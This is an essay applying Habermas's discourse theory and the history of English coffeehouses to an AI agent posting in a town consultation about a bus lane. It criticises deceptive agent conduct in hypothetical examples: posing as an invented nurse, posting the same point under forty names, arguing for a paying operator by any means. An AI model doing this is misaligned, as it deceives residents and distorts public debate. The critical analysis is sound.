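# Habermas's Ideal Speech Situation and the Coffeehouse as a Standard for AI in Public Debate

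## What Habermas meant by communicative action and ideal speech

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. Much of his work concerns what people must assume about one another when they try to settle something by talking. He once used the term "ideal speech situation" for the conditions that serious argument presupposes: open access, an equal voice for everyone, sincerity and no coercion. Political theorists have long judged parliaments and newspapers by conditions of this kind. Writers and engineers now apply them to AI agents (language models set up to act over several steps) that read, write, rank or vote in a public discussion.

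Suppose a town runs an online consultation on whether to give one lane of Station Road to buses. After a few hundred residents have commented, an AI agent posts: "The council should build the bus lane, because it would cut six minutes from the morning ride to the hospital." The post is polite and on topic, and it gives a reason. What would make it a fair contribution?

Checking the six-minute figure is only part of the answer. A true figure can come from an agent that a bus company has told to win by any means, or from one that has posted the same point under forty names, while a false one can be an honest mistake. Habermas's theory helps here because it covers not only the content of a remark but also what the speaker is doing with it and what the others are free to do in reply.

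### Reaching an understanding and getting one's way

Communicative action is Habermas's term for coordinating with others by reaching an understanding that each could accept for reasons. In strategic action, a person treats others as factors to influence to achieve an aim already fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he derived these two types by combining two distinctions: whether an action aims at success or agreement, and whether it involves other people. Digging a drainage ditch alone aims at success and involves nobody else, so Habermas classes it as instrumental action. Strategic action also aims at success but involves other people. Communicative action always involves other people, since nobody can reach an agreement alone.

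A speaker can want something and still act communicatively rather than strategically. Habermas (1984), in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, describes people who come to an understanding in order to coordinate their actions, while still pursuing their own aims. A resident who rides the number 14 every day, and says so, acts communicatively as long as she lets the outcome depend on whether the others accept her reasons.

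In one passage of 1981, Habermas defined communicative action more strictly, as talk in which all participants pursue "illocutionary aims and only illocutionary aims". The term "illocutionary" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated what a person does *in* saying something (asserting, promising, warning) from the effects a person brings about *by* saying it (persuading, frightening), which he called perlocutionary. Taken literally, the 1981 definition would exclude almost everybody, because people nearly always want more from a conversation than to make themselves understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a later version, in which speakers pursue their illocutionary aims "without reservation" and seek any further effect only by way of them. The agent on the consultation page may well be seeking a vote for the lane. Under this more usable definition,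 it can still take part in communicative action as long as it seeks the vote solely through reasons that residents can inspect and reject.

Some strategic action is open, in that everybody can see what is going on. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives the plainest examples, threatening people or paying them. On Station Road, a bus operator might announce that it will close its depot unless the lane goes ahead, or two residents might trade support, one backing the lane and the other backing cheaper parking permits. Habermas did not think politics could do without such dealing. In his work of the early 1970s, he accepted compromise as the fallback where people cannot justify a policy to one another by argument. But a bargain mostly reflects how strong each side was, so the town learns little from it about whether the lane is a good idea.

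Concealed strategic action is harder to deal with. Alan Gross, quoting a 1982 text by Habermas, describes two forms of it. In manipulation, at least one participant deceives the others by seeming to accept the conditions of communicative action while secretly breaking them. An operator who has the agent post as "a nurse on the early shift", when there is no nurse, is manipulating the residents. In systematically distorted communication, the person deceived is the speaker. An example is a shopkeeper who honestly believes he is arguing about pedestrian safety, although the only safety points he ever finds convincing are those that protect the parking outside his door. Habermas wrote an essay on this problem in 1974, "Reflections on Communicative Pathology", which Habermas (2001) includes in English translation.

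The concept of self-deception is hard to apply to an AI agent because it presupposes a self to deceive. But something similar can happen if training has biased a model towards one side of an issue without its operator knowing. Residents then receive biased arguments even though no person decided to bias them.

Habermas also made a bolder claim, that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. The nurse story, for example, works only because readers assume that people who describe their shifts are telling the truth. This is persuasive as an observation about lying, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think his argument fails as a general theory of action. One complaint is that he redefined Austin's two terms so that "illocutionary" already meant communicative and "perlocutionary" already meant strategic, which builds the conclusion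 into the premises. Uwe Steinhoff holds that communicative uses depend on strategic ones instead. Joseph Heath defends Habermas with a different argument, that purely strategic agents could never account for language. The distinction between the two kinds of talk is useful to someone running a consultation whichever depends on the other.

A second criticism, with more practical weight, concerns Habermas's tendency to describe the strategic actor as selfish. In *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, Baurmann quotes his description of this actor's calculation of success as "egocentric." Several critics have replied that people can also act strategically for others, or together with them, and that selfishness is incidental to the distinction between strategic and communicative action. They are right, and the point matters for AI agents, which may have no interests of their own.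 If strategic meant selfish, every agent without interests would automatically count as non-strategic, including one that invents nurses on behalf of a charity.

### Three claims inside one sentence

Habermas argued that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding implicitly claims that the statement is true, that the speech act is right by shared norms, and that the speaker is sincere. He called these validity claims. The speaker in effect guarantees that good reasons could be given if someone asked, and the hearer is free to say yes or no. Habermas also based his account of meaning on this idea, writing that "we understand a speech-act when we know what makes it acceptable".

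A resident may challenge the truth claim in the bus-lane post by asking where the six-minute figure came from, what time of day it applies to, and what it is being compared with. She may also question something the post takes for granted, such as whether the route still serves the hospital. The speaker must then give evidence, which could be timetable data, a traffic model, or measurements from a similar street.

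The claim to rightness is less visible and has two parts. First, "the council should" presumes that quicker journeys for bus passengers justify longer queues for drivers. A resident can accept the six minutes and still reject this, and more traffic data will not answer his objection. The speaker must offer a norm he might share, such as that road space should go to whatever moves the most people, and a reason to think it applies here. Second, the act of posting presumes that the agent is entitled to comment. If the council invited residents to comment, someone may object that the agent is not entitled to, and then the agent or its operator must explain on whose behalf it speaks and under what rule of the forum.

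A different doubt concerns sincerity, such as whether the agent would have argued against the lane if a taxi firm had set the agent up. Argument settles such doubts poorly, because a speaker suspected of lying gains little by insisting. People usually check whether the speaker's conduct fits the words. For an agent, that means checking its instructions, who pays for it, and what it has posted elsewhere under other names. Whether a language model has beliefs to be sincere about is disputed, but its operator certainly has intentions and should at least disclose them when the agent's sincerity is challenged.

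Habermas based his three claims on a scheme from the psychologist Karl Bühler, in which every use of language relates to the world, to a hearer and to a speaker. He defended the choice by arguing that a hearer can always reject an utterance on exactly three grounds. Andreas Dorschel objected that a hearer can also reject it for its volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Habermas's defence circular, so the three claims are best treated as a working assumption. Dorschel's objection also applies to online forums. An agent that posts a true, fair and well-meant comment every ninety seconds is doing something wrong, but the problem is hard to classify as a failure of rightness.

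Heath raised a deeper objection, that Habermas seems to move, without justification, from understanding a remark to accepting it. Understanding a statement of fact plausibly does require some idea of what would support it, but a person can understand "the council should build the lane" without knowing how anyone would justify it, still less agreeing. Habermas later tried to fix this by distinguishing a weak form of communicative action, in which people share reasons about how the world is, from a strong form, in which they also share norms that bind what they do. This leaves much of the theory unproved, but the distinction describes real consultations rather well. Station Road's residents, for example, could all accept the six minutes and still be evenly divided over the lane.

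### From conversation to discourse

Most validity claims pass without comment. People who talk about a bus lane do not first establish what a bus is, that pushing into a queue is rude, or that missing a hospital appointment is bad. Habermas, following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, called this background the lifeworld, the stock of familiar knowledge that people draw on when they speak and can never lay out all at once. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), he divided it into inherited culture, settled social ties, and the abilities of the persons involved. He explained that reasons stay in that background as long as hearers find what others say credible, and that every "no" interrupts the routine and brings some of those reasons out.

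Habermas contrasted the lifeworld with the system, his term for the economy and public administration, where money and official power coordinate what people do without anyone having to be convinced. He valued the relief this brings, since people don't have to debate things like the price of bread. But he worried that money and power would spread into parts of life that depend on agreement, which he called the colonisation of the lifeworld. A town consultation involves both the system and the lifeworld, because an administration has asked people for their reasons.

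Suppose a resident rejects the claim and writes that six minutes is nonsense. The others might ignore her, defer to the council's engineer, call a vote or examine the claim. Habermas calls only the last of these "discourse". In discourse, people test a disputed claim by argument, aiming to convince everyone in the exchange. He describes argument as "a court of appeal" for everyday communication, where people can keep communicating by other means after routine has failed and before anyone resorts to force.

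On the consultation page, the resident might post arrival times that show a saving of three minutes. The agent replies that its figure comes from a traffic count. A third person notices that the count took place in term time, when the school run adds traffic. The group ends up with a narrower claim that most of them can accept, a saving of three minutes in the holidays and six in term. They have replaced the broken agreement with a better one, and ordinary conversation can resume.

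Habermas did not think discourse had to be gentle. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) wrote that "to argue is to contradict" and denied that democratic debate should resemble a convivial university seminar. People learn from each other only through objections, so an agent that agrees with every commenter would contribute nothing to discourse in this sense.

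What keeps such an exchange from turning into a brawl is a set of rules, which Habermas arranged on three levels. The lowest holds the rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself and using words consistently. Above it come rules about how speakers conduct themselves: they assert only what they believe, and when someone asks for a justification they either give one or give a reason for withholding it. At the top are the rules that protect the process from pressure and inequality, so that only what he called the "unforced force of the better argument" decides. For this level he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who had published "Eine Theorie des praktischen Diskurses" in 1978; Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990), in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, print both men's essays in English. In paraphrase:

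1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, may introduce any assertion, and may express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights.

Habermas offered the list as a sample and never published a complete one. The right to express needs is easy to overlook. A woman who writes that she is eighty and cannot stand at a bus stop for twenty minutes has not made an argument, but she has the right to say this, and the others have to take it into account. The right to question is of little use without answers. If the agent posts its figure of six minutes and never answers residents' challenges, it has broken the rule on justification just as much as if it had refused outright.

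Habermas meant the rules to describe what people already assume when they argue, so it is an open question whether an organiser can use them as a checklist.

### Why arguers cannot avoid these assumptions

The phrase "ideal speech situation" has caused a good deal of confusion because it sounds like a perfect meeting that someone might convene. In the 2016 interview with Krüger and colleagues, Habermas called the term quite misleading because it made a thing out of what he had meant as a set of assumptions. People who argue in earnest assume that they are talking about the same world, that the others mean what they say and can answer for it, that only good reasons count, and that any agreement is fragile because it depends on everybody's yes or no. These assumptions are often false, but people still make them when they argue, because without them there would be no point in offering anyone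 a reason.

Habermas used voting as a comparison. Nobody would vote without supposing that each vote counts. That supposition is idealised, and voters know about safe seats and party donors, but they still make it when they vote. If experience contradicts it for long enough, they stay at home or turn to populists. A consultation can fail in the same way. Residents who discover that half the comments came from one operator's agents will probably write fewer of their own next time.

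Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague and ally, spoke of an "ideal communication community" and defended the idea against the charge that it was a dangerous utopia. In the essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr reprint, he replied that an ethics based on it does not require a picture of a perfect society or predict that one will come, though he granted that it anticipates something better than what exists.

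Habermas's claim that arguers cannot avoid these assumptions is weaker than it sounds. He reasoned from an empirical fact about modern societies, that they have no substitute for language as a means of coordinating what people do and passing on a shared culture. People therefore have to talk, and in talking they raise validity claims, which commits them to the rules for testing such claims. He also regarded his list of assumptions as open to correction.

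Habermas chose the rules on the list using a test he shared with Apel, the performative contradiction. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines it as a clash between what a speaker claims and something that must hold for the act of claiming to count as valid. The stock example, from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is "It is raining but I don't believe it." This isn't an ordinary contradiction, since both halves could be true, but nobody can seriously assert them together, because asserting something means presenting oneself as believing it. Sincerity therefore passes the test, since speakers rely on it even while denying it. A post that recommends the bus lane but carries a notice that nobody stands behind its contents comes close to Moore's sentence.

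The main weakness of the argument is that it can show that a person who argues relies on a rule, but not that the rule is a good one or that anybody ought to argue in the first place. A councillor who says "we have the votes, so let's not discuss it" commits no contradiction. Apel believed that the test could yield a final justification for a minimal ethics. Habermas did not, at least in print; according to Christoph Lumer, he attempted such a justification in the manuscript of his 1983 book and then took it out. In the published version, he uses the test only to discover the rules.

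The argument also works better for some rules than for others. Moore's sentence, which violates sincerity, is plainly odd. But suppose a planner reports, "The arguments convinced us, though we asked nobody under eighteen." That may be a poor way to plan a street, but the report is contradictory only if we already assume that a conviction is properly reasoned only when everyone affected had the chance to object, which is the rule in question. The argument therefore gives much less support to open access, the rule that matters most to anyone deciding who may post in a forum, than to sincerity. Open access probably needs a separate defence, based on fairness or the value of hearing more objections.

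### The idea from 1962 to 2022

Habermas set out his rules for ideal speech later than his first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), which was a work of history. It traced how a public sphere, a space between state and private life where people discuss common affairs and form public opinion, developed in coffeehouses and other settings in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He argued that by the middle of the twentieth century, interest groups and public relations had turned a reasoning public into an audience that applauds decisions already taken. In the book, he judged this decline by the ideals of the earlier period, but he did not explain why those ideals should bind anyone else.

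He looked for that account in language. In essays of 1968 he separated "labour", which aims at technical control, from "interaction", which aims at mutual understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he feared that governments would turn questions about how people want to live together into technical problems for experts. He sketched a theory of communicative competence in lectures at Princeton in 1971, and he dated the first appearance in print of the phrase "ideal speech situation" to 1972. In the two volumes of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, published in 1981, he made the distinction between communicative and strategic action part of a theory of modern society.

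Two years later, Habermas introduced discourse ethics, which applies the rules of argument to morality. Under its principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve it as participants in a practical discourse. A companion principle, (U), requires that all of them can accept the consequences that everyone's following the norm would have for each person's interests. Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. Hardly anyone, even among his followers, thinks the derivation succeeds, and he gradually retreated to calling (U) a hypothesis.

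Habermas continued to insist that people test moral principles in real discussion with others, whereas Kant thought a person could test them alone. Critics have pointed out that the people affected can never all attend, so those present must sometimes argue on behalf of those absent, and the more they do this, the less Habermas's approach differs from Kant's.

*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) applied the theory to law and democracy, and lowered the demands on ordinary debate. Habermas distinguished the formal public sphere of parliaments and courts, which follow procedures and reach decisions, from an informal one he described as "wild", where anyone may raise any issue. Informal debate brings problems to light and filters opinion for formal bodies to act on. The argument over Station Road belongs mainly to the informal side, even if the council hosts it, because the council still makes the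 decision.

In his 2022 essay, written when he was past ninety, Habermas returned to the subject of the first book and asked what digital media had done to the public sphere. He thought the platform was the new element. Newspapers and broadcasters choose, edit and answer for what they publish, while platforms give users an empty space to fill and disclaim responsibility for what users write there. This makes every user a potential author, as printing once made everyone a potential reader. Habermas asked how long it had taken before everyone could read, and people have to learn to be authors too. In the meantime, they have lost the editors who used to check claims before publication, and many have withdrawn into circles that confirm what they already think. Platforms also aren't neutral channels, since algorithms steer what users see and the companies profit from the data.

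Habermas most feared a change in how people perceive the public sphere itself. Someone who mainly hears agreement may come to regard the wider public as just another rival camp. He wrote that in the United States under Donald Trump, almost half the population could no longer exchange content "in the currency of criticisable validity claims". People's inability to recognise false reports as false worried him more than the reports themselves. In the bus-lane case, a resident who hears "six minutes" would now ask which side the figure helps rather than where it came from.

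The evidence for this is weaker than Habermas's writing suggests, as he acknowledged. He cited German surveys in which the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020, and from 40 per cent to 6 per cent among people aged 14 to 29. These figures measure which media people use, not how well they argue. A European survey from the end of 2019 even points the other way, since 77 per cent named television as a main source of national political news and only 20 per cent named social media. Habermas wrote that the data were lacking to test his central hypothesis that heavy users of social media no longer see the public sphere as including everybody.

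The essay also says that consensus in the public sphere is "in any case unattainable", although Habermas is commonly thought to have expected it. He judged debate by the quality of the contributions and presupposed agreement only on the basic principles of the constitution. By that standard, a consultation has not failed just because the town is still divided over its bus lane.

Habermas was writing about people who post and algorithms that sort the posts. He did not discuss software that writes posts, but his remedy extends to it fairly easily. He thought competition law was the wrong tool and argued that platforms should be liable for false or deceptive content they spread, even when they neither produce nor edit it. By that reasoning, the town would bear some responsibility for the agent's six minutes as soon as they appeared on its site.

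## The coffeehouse as a model of open debate, and what historians found

In his 1962 book, Habermas traced the public sphere to the coffeehouses of London, the salons of Paris and the literary societies of Germany. He dated the golden age of the English coffeehouse from 1680 to 1730, when customers argued about plays and poems and then, increasingly, about trade and government. His later rules of discourse have much in common with what he thought went on in coffeehouses. Historians have since compared his account with licences, petitions and import records, and much of it has not held up. Some of what they found is more useful than his account to someone who runs a forum.

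### The three features Habermas saw

Women shaped the Paris salons, the London coffeehouses were for men, and some German societies met in private. But according to Habermas, people in all of them set rank aside, opened common concerns to question, and treated access as open in principle.

According to Habermas, people disregarded differences in rank while they talked, even though they did not consider a lord and a grocer equals. A title, an office or a debt was not supposed to decide who won an argument, and what he called "a tact befitting equals" replaced the usual display of rank. In the salons, sons of princes mixed with sons of watchmakers.

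The common concerns were matters over which church and state had previously held final authority. Habermas attributed the change to the market. When courts and churches commissioned most paintings and music, they also decided what the works were for. Once publishers and concert societies sold culture to anyone who could pay, buyers had to form their own opinions of it, which they did through discussion. In the 1740s the French critic La Font argued that anyone may judge a painting on exhibition, just as anyone may judge a printed book. People who had practised criticism on novels then began to criticise government ministers.

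Habermas argued that no circle could close itself off entirely, because its members discussed things that any reader could buy and saw themselves as part of a larger public. By "any reader" he meant people with property and education. He acknowledged that more than half of Britain's population lived on the margins of subsistence at the start of the eighteenth century, and that most of the poor could not read.

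Print connected the coffeehouses with one another. After Joseph Addison and Richard Steele started the *Tatler* in 1709, coffeehouse customers discussed its essays and wrote to the editor, who published a selection of the letters each week, which prompted further discussion. Readers later posted their letters through the jaws of a lion's head on the west side of Button's coffeehouse. A remark made at one table could reach hundreds of others, but only if an editor selected it.

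Habermas thought that this public declined because it grew. The newcomers had less property and could not set aside wages and poverty as private matters, so inequality became a subject of debate. Parties, companies and pressure groups took up these conflicts and bargained over them with a state that was increasingly intervening in the economy. Much of the bargaining bypassed public argument. Habermas called the result "refeudalization", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the public had again become an audience, as it had been for medieval kings and nobles.

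If Habermas was right, the early public argued as calmly as it did partly because the people with the most to complain about were not part of it. His history therefore offers no example of a public with both wide access and calm argument, the combination most organisers of a consultation want.

### Inside an English coffeehouse

*The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan, 2004) dates the first English coffeehouse to 1650, in Oxford, and the first in London to 1652. A decade later London had eighty-two coffeehouse keepers, according to a figure from the historian Markman Ellis repeated in *Where was the coffee in early modern England?* (Withington, 2020). By 1700 there may have been a thousand coffeehouses. Habermas put the number at 3,000 within the following decade, which looks too high.

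A man paid a penny for a seat in a coffeehouse, which some writers describe as an entrance fee and others as the price of a dish of coffee. He sat where he liked at a common table and could read newspapers that many customers would not have bought for themselves. A pamphlet of 1661 called the coffeehouse "free to all Comers". According to a review of Cowan's and Ellis's books in the London Review of Books, coffee cost less than wine and about a tenth as much as tea.

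Some of the best evidence that ranks mixed in coffeehouses comes from people who disliked it. A satirist of 1673, reprinted in Internet History Sourcebooks' *The First English Coffee-Houses, c. 1670-1675*, complained that "each man seems a leveller, and ranks and files himself as he lists", and placed a worthy lawyer next to a pickpocket. Satirists exaggerate, but readers would not have found this joke funny if they had never seen anything like it.

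Some houses also had written rules. The best known appear in a 1674 verse broadside, "The Rules and Orders of the Coffee-House". Vitale, in *7 Taboos From a 17th-Century Coffeehouse*, takes it as a record of how customers behaved. Under these rules, gentry and tradesmen may sit together, and nobody need give up his seat to someone of higher rank. Anyone who swears forfeits twelve pence, and anyone who starts a quarrel buys each man present a dish of coffee. The rules also forbid cards, dice, meddling with sacred things and speaking irreverently about affairs of state. Religion and the state were among the subjects that Habermas thought the coffeehouses had opened to question. If they did, they went against these rules.

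The broadside was an advertisement for coffee, and it is unclear whether any keeper ever collected the twelve pence. The surviving rules of the Manchester Coffee Room of 1793 read more like a working document. Chetham's Library's *Cup of coffee anyone* records that anyone who carried off a newspaper, or cut out even an advertisement, faced expulsion and could not return, "whether he be a Subscriber or otherwise". Another rule forbade customers to put on or pull off their boots in the room. The rules protected the newspapers everyone had come to share and treated paying members the same as visitors.

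The Rota Club was the most deliberate experiment in coffeehouse debate. It met at Miles's coffeehouse in New Palace Yard, Westminster, in the winter of 1659–60, when England had no king and no settled constitution. Its central figure was James Harrington, whose *Oceana* set out a plan for a republic, and it took its name from his proposal to replace some members of Parliament each year by rotation. According to Pascal Bonenfant's *Early Political Clubs*, Harrington lectured every night on the advantages of a commonwealth and of the ballot. The antiquary John Aubrey, quoted on the website Pepys' Diary, described the club's large, purpose-built oval table, which had a passage down the middle so that Miles could deliver the coffee.

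The members debated a proposition and then voted by dropping their ballots in a box. Samuel Pepys, who paid eighteen pence to join, described one such evening in his diary for 17 January 1660. Harrington had argued that ancient Rome did not have a settled government. The members agreed with him when they answered aloud but voted against him by ballot. Pepys gives no numbers, and this was only one evening, but some members may have voted against Harrington in secret because they did not want to contradict him to his face.

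The Rota did not outlast the return of the monarchy in 1660. It was far less open than the coffeehouse it met in, since joining cost as much as eighteen dishes of coffee.

### Who came, and what they talked about

Historians disagree about how broad the coffeehouse public was. Steven Pincus has argued that men and women of every class, all over the country, took to coffeehouses within a few years, mainly for news. On his account, the public was broader than Habermas's bourgeois one. Withington doubts this because so little coffee was imported. Even in the mid-1680s, imports would have been enough for at most about 50,000 people, or 1.5 per cent of those aged fifteen and over, to drink half a litre a day. He also objects that Pincus warned against reading satirical dialogues as fact, but then relied on the same dialogues to show how popular the houses were.

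The import figures are still compatible with busy coffeehouses in London. Coffee dishes were small, and Withington estimates that half a litre filled about a dozen, so the imported beans could have made some 600,000 dishes a day. That would have been plenty for a city of perhaps half a million people, most of whom did not go to a coffeehouse every day. His case is stronger outside London, because there is little hard evidence of provincial coffeehouses before the 1690s.

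Women ran about a fifth of London's coffeehouses but seldom visited them as customers. Cowan found hardly any formal rules against it, but customers talked about business, science and politics, which men assumed did not interest women, and a woman who came in would not have felt welcome. There were also official restrictions on other customers. The vice-chancellor of Cambridge licensed coffeehouses on condition that they served no scholar below the degree of Master of Arts unless his tutor was with him.

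Customers also sorted themselves by party, trade and origin. By the 1680s Whigs went to the Amsterdam, while Tories went to Sam's, Ozinda's or the Cocoa Tree. Merchants had Lloyd's, physicians had Child's, and London's Scots had at least three houses of their own. A stranger could walk into any of these for a penny, but his neighbours could tell which side he was on from the house he chose. Much of the variety that Habermas admired was therefore between coffeehouses rather than within them, and a man could spend years in them and mostly hear agreement.

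Habermas wrote that the laws of the market, like those of the state, were in principle suspended in coffeehouses. In practice, men sold shares there, insured ships and houses, and auctioned paintings and whale oil. Ellis describes the coffeehouse as a masculine space for news, reading, business, gossip and intelligence, and nothing suggests that customers kept these activities separate. A merchant who argued for war with the Dutch might own cargo that a war would make more valuable, and his listeners might not know it.

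Lawrence Klein links the coffeehouse to the growth of a "culture of politeness", an urbane way of behaving that did not depend on the court or the clergy. In 1711 Steele wrote of customers who came to "relish calm and ordinary Life". But he and Addison were promoting good manners, and they also complained of bores, fops and a "rabble" with opinions about politics. At the Amsterdam coffeehouse, the anti-Catholic agitator Titus Oates brawled with another customer, and dishes of hot coffee flew across the room. Cowan concludes that Habermas mistook the ideal world of Addison and Steele's essays for London's real coffeehouses. Cowan seems right about the conversation, but too many contemporaries, both friendly and hostile, were struck by the mixing of ranks for it to have been purely an essayist's invention.

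### The ban of 1675 and the informers

Charles II had wanted to be rid of the coffeehouses for years. In 1666 his chancellor, the Earl of Clarendon, proposed banning them and using spies to record what people said against the government. William Coventry talked the king out of it, arguing that coffee brought in tax and that the king's friends spoke more freely in coffeehouses than they dared elsewhere. In 1672 Charles forbade his subjects to spread false news or meddle in affairs of state in conversation, and ordered anyone who heard such talk in a coffeehouse to report the speaker.

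On 29 December 1675, Charles II issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, ordering every coffeehouse to close from 10 January. He complained that tradesmen wasted time there and that "idle and disaffected persons" spread "False, malicious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. He told magistrates to cancel all existing licences. A keeper who went on selling coffee, chocolate, sherbet or tea to drink on the premises would forfeit five pounds a month and face harsher penalties if he persisted.

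He backed down within ten days. Cowan's research points to commercial and legal reasons. Coffeehouse keepers held licences under a 1663 act of Parliament, and on 6 January a large group of them told the king that the ban would ruin them, since they had bought stock, signed leases and taken on apprentices. The king's lawyers found that the licences in Middlesex had all expired, but many in the City of London had not, and the judges could not agree whether the king could revoke what a statute had authorised. Habermas's readers have often repeated a traditional account in which free discussion defeated an absolute monarch, but in their petitions the keepers defended their trade and their licences and did not argue that public debate was good for the country.

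Pincus and Cowan agree that the king tried to suppress the coffeehouses when he did because strict royalist churchmen were briefly dominant at court. They disagree about why he failed, and the petitions and legal advice support Cowan's explanation. Public anger probably contributed to his failure, since one observer described London as "in a mutinous condition", but the judges' disagreement was over the licences.

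On 8 January the king let the houses stay open until midsummer, on condition that every keeper sign a bond promising to refuse scandalous papers, prevent scandalous talk about the government and its ministers, and report any such talk to the authorities. The houses survived, although Edmund Verney, a country gentleman, had thought that making keepers "betray their guests" would close them more effectively than the proclamation. The king extended the permission in July 1676 and again in January 1677, while reserving the right to withdraw it, and customers kept coming and talking.

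Londoners of the 1670s argued a good deal about politics in coffeehouses, though informers were among them and some of those informers served the coffee. In October 1676 the government abandoned a naval expedition against Algiers because the plan had leaked into the coffeehouses, and the privy council questioned keepers about where the story came from. Keepers also had to satisfy magistrates of their loyalty, usually by attending the parish church, and in 1682 Charles II wanted those in the City to vote for his candidates if they expected their licences to be renewed. Habermas later defined discourse as excluding coercion, but no keeper could have offered customers that protection, and there is no way of knowing what the more cautious among them left unsaid.

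### The objections of Fraser and Schudson

The book appeared in English only in 1989, and the two best-known criticisms by American scholars soon followed. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that people in such a room set status aside in name only. A conversation among supposed equals still has a style, and those who grew up with it are heard more easily. The politeness that Klein describes is a good example, since a fishwife could have afforded the penny but would still have sounded out of place.

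Fraser also objected to restricting debate to common concerns, because somebody has to decide what counts as common. *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit* (Plot, 2009) summarises her view that exclusion is clearest where a group cannot get its disadvantages taken into account or its issues accepted as matters of common concern. Domestic violence, for example, was long treated as a private matter. In the Station Road consultation, a moderator might delete a comment about a broken lift at the bus station as a personal complaint, even though the broken lift determines whether a wheelchair user can benefit from the lane.

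People who were not heard in general debate built their own publics, which Fraser called "subaltern counterpublics". Feminists, for instance, used their own journals, bookshops and meetings to find terms such as "sexual harassment" for women's experiences that had no name, and then brought those terms into general debate. On this view, separate groups can improve the wider debate, provided that their ideas eventually reach it.

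Habermas conceded much of this. He admitted that he had neglected the "plebeian" public of working people, and he accepted that a society contains many overlapping publics and that arguments can pass between them. In his 1992 reply, he also granted that the exclusion of women had shaped the bourgeois public sphere, because it rested on households headed by men. He still argued that when a public claims to be open, it gives outsiders grounds for demanding entry. This is a fair point, though such demands could go unmet for a long time. English women did not get the vote until more than two centuries after the first coffeehouse opened.

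In "Was There Ever a Public Sphere?", the sociologist Michael Schudson examined how many Americans took part in politics and how far they argued rationally about public affairs. Colonial town meetings drew limited numbers and valued harmony over open disagreement. Many more people voted in the nineteenth century, but parties brought them to the polls with parades and appeals to loyalty at least as much as with arguments. Schudson found no period that combined broad participation with reasoned debate, and without such a period, later politics could not have declined from that standard.

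Schudson's evidence is American, whereas Habermas wrote about Britain, France and Germany, but the British record does not look much better. Habermas conceded in 1962 that the coffeehouses, salons and societies had never fully realised the idea of such a public. He claimed only that the idea had taken hold there and had consequences. Thirty years later he also said that his account of a straight decline from a debating public to a consuming one was too simple. Schudson's doubt is a strong objection to Habermas's history but a much weaker one to his standard, which by then he based on language rather than on that history.

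### Rules, habits and myths

The house rules are the part of the coffeehouse that a forum designer can copy most directly, because a keeper could post and enforce them. Everyone paid the same low price for the same seat. In an online consultation, this would mean that nobody can pay for a more prominent place and that a councillor's comment is ordered by the same rule as anyone else's. The papers stayed in the room, undamaged, and the council could likewise keep the Station Road traffic count where every resident sees the same complete version, instead of leaving each side to circulate its own extract. Penalties were known in advance and, in Manchester at least, applied to subscribers and visitors alike. The council could also borrow the Rota Club's secret ballot after an open debate, and publish the result beside a show of hands to find out whether the two differ.

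Talking to strangers, writing to the editor and keeping one's temper were habits that grew up among regulars who expected to meet again the next day. They are unlikely to develop on a site where each visitor leaves one comment and never returns. Other habits worked against openness. Whigs and Tories went to separate houses though no rule required it, and women were kept from the table largely by custom. Even if a site's terms of use exclude no one, the organiser still has to count who takes part and invite those who are missing. If residents choose their own discussion groups, they will probably sort themselves as Londoners did, so the organiser may want to assign them to mixed groups after they have had time to confer with people in their own position.

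Coffeehouses were commercial premises, and their keepers depended on official permission. It is a myth that everyone came, that business stayed outside and that customers spoke beyond the reach of the state. A modern forum also has an owner, and often a government behind it, with interests in what people say. Londoners could at least read about the keepers' bond in the official *London Gazette* within days of the king's retreat. Before the residents of Station Road write anything, the council should tell them just as plainly who reads their comments, how long it keeps them and who else it may give them to.

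## Turning the ideal into six tests, and the objections to doing so

House rules like those of the coffeehouse would help the Station Road organisers run their consultation, but would not help them judge the AI agent that posts in it. To do that, they need questions about the agent that somebody can answer from records. Habermas's rules of discourse and his three validity claims yield six tests: access, equal voice, openness to question, sincerity, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and change of position for reasons. This list is a working tool that Habermas did not write, and he objected to similar lists.

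### Where the tests come from

The access test restates the rule that anyone able to speak and act may take part. The equal voice test comes from the rights to introduce any assertion and to express attitudes, desires and needs. Those rights are of little use to someone whose comment is on page nine and goes unread. The equal voice test also covers the agent that posts a fair comment every ninety seconds, whose behavior was hard to fault under the three validity claims.

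The test of openness to question combines the right to challenge any assertion with the duty to justify it on request or explain why not. It also covers the claims to truth and rightness. There is no separate test of whether the agent's statements are true, because the organisers would then have to settle the questions residents came to argue about. They can more easily check that the figure of six minutes has a source and that somebody replies when a resident disputes it.

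Sincerity is both a rule of argument and a validity claim. For an agent, it mainly means presenting an identity and purpose that match its operator's instructions.

The test of coercion and manipulation is broader than the rule behind it, which only forbids pressure that keeps speakers from using their rights. Manipulation can leave those rights intact, since a resident misled by the invented nurse is still free to post. The test includes manipulation because of Habermas's account of concealed strategic action.

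The test of whether people change position for reasons has the weakest basis in the text, since none of the listed rules mentions it. But it follows from Habermas's definition of discourse as an attempt to convince people by argument. Someone whom no argument could persuade is giving reasons for show. The test requires only that if people change their minds, they do so because of an argument or new information.

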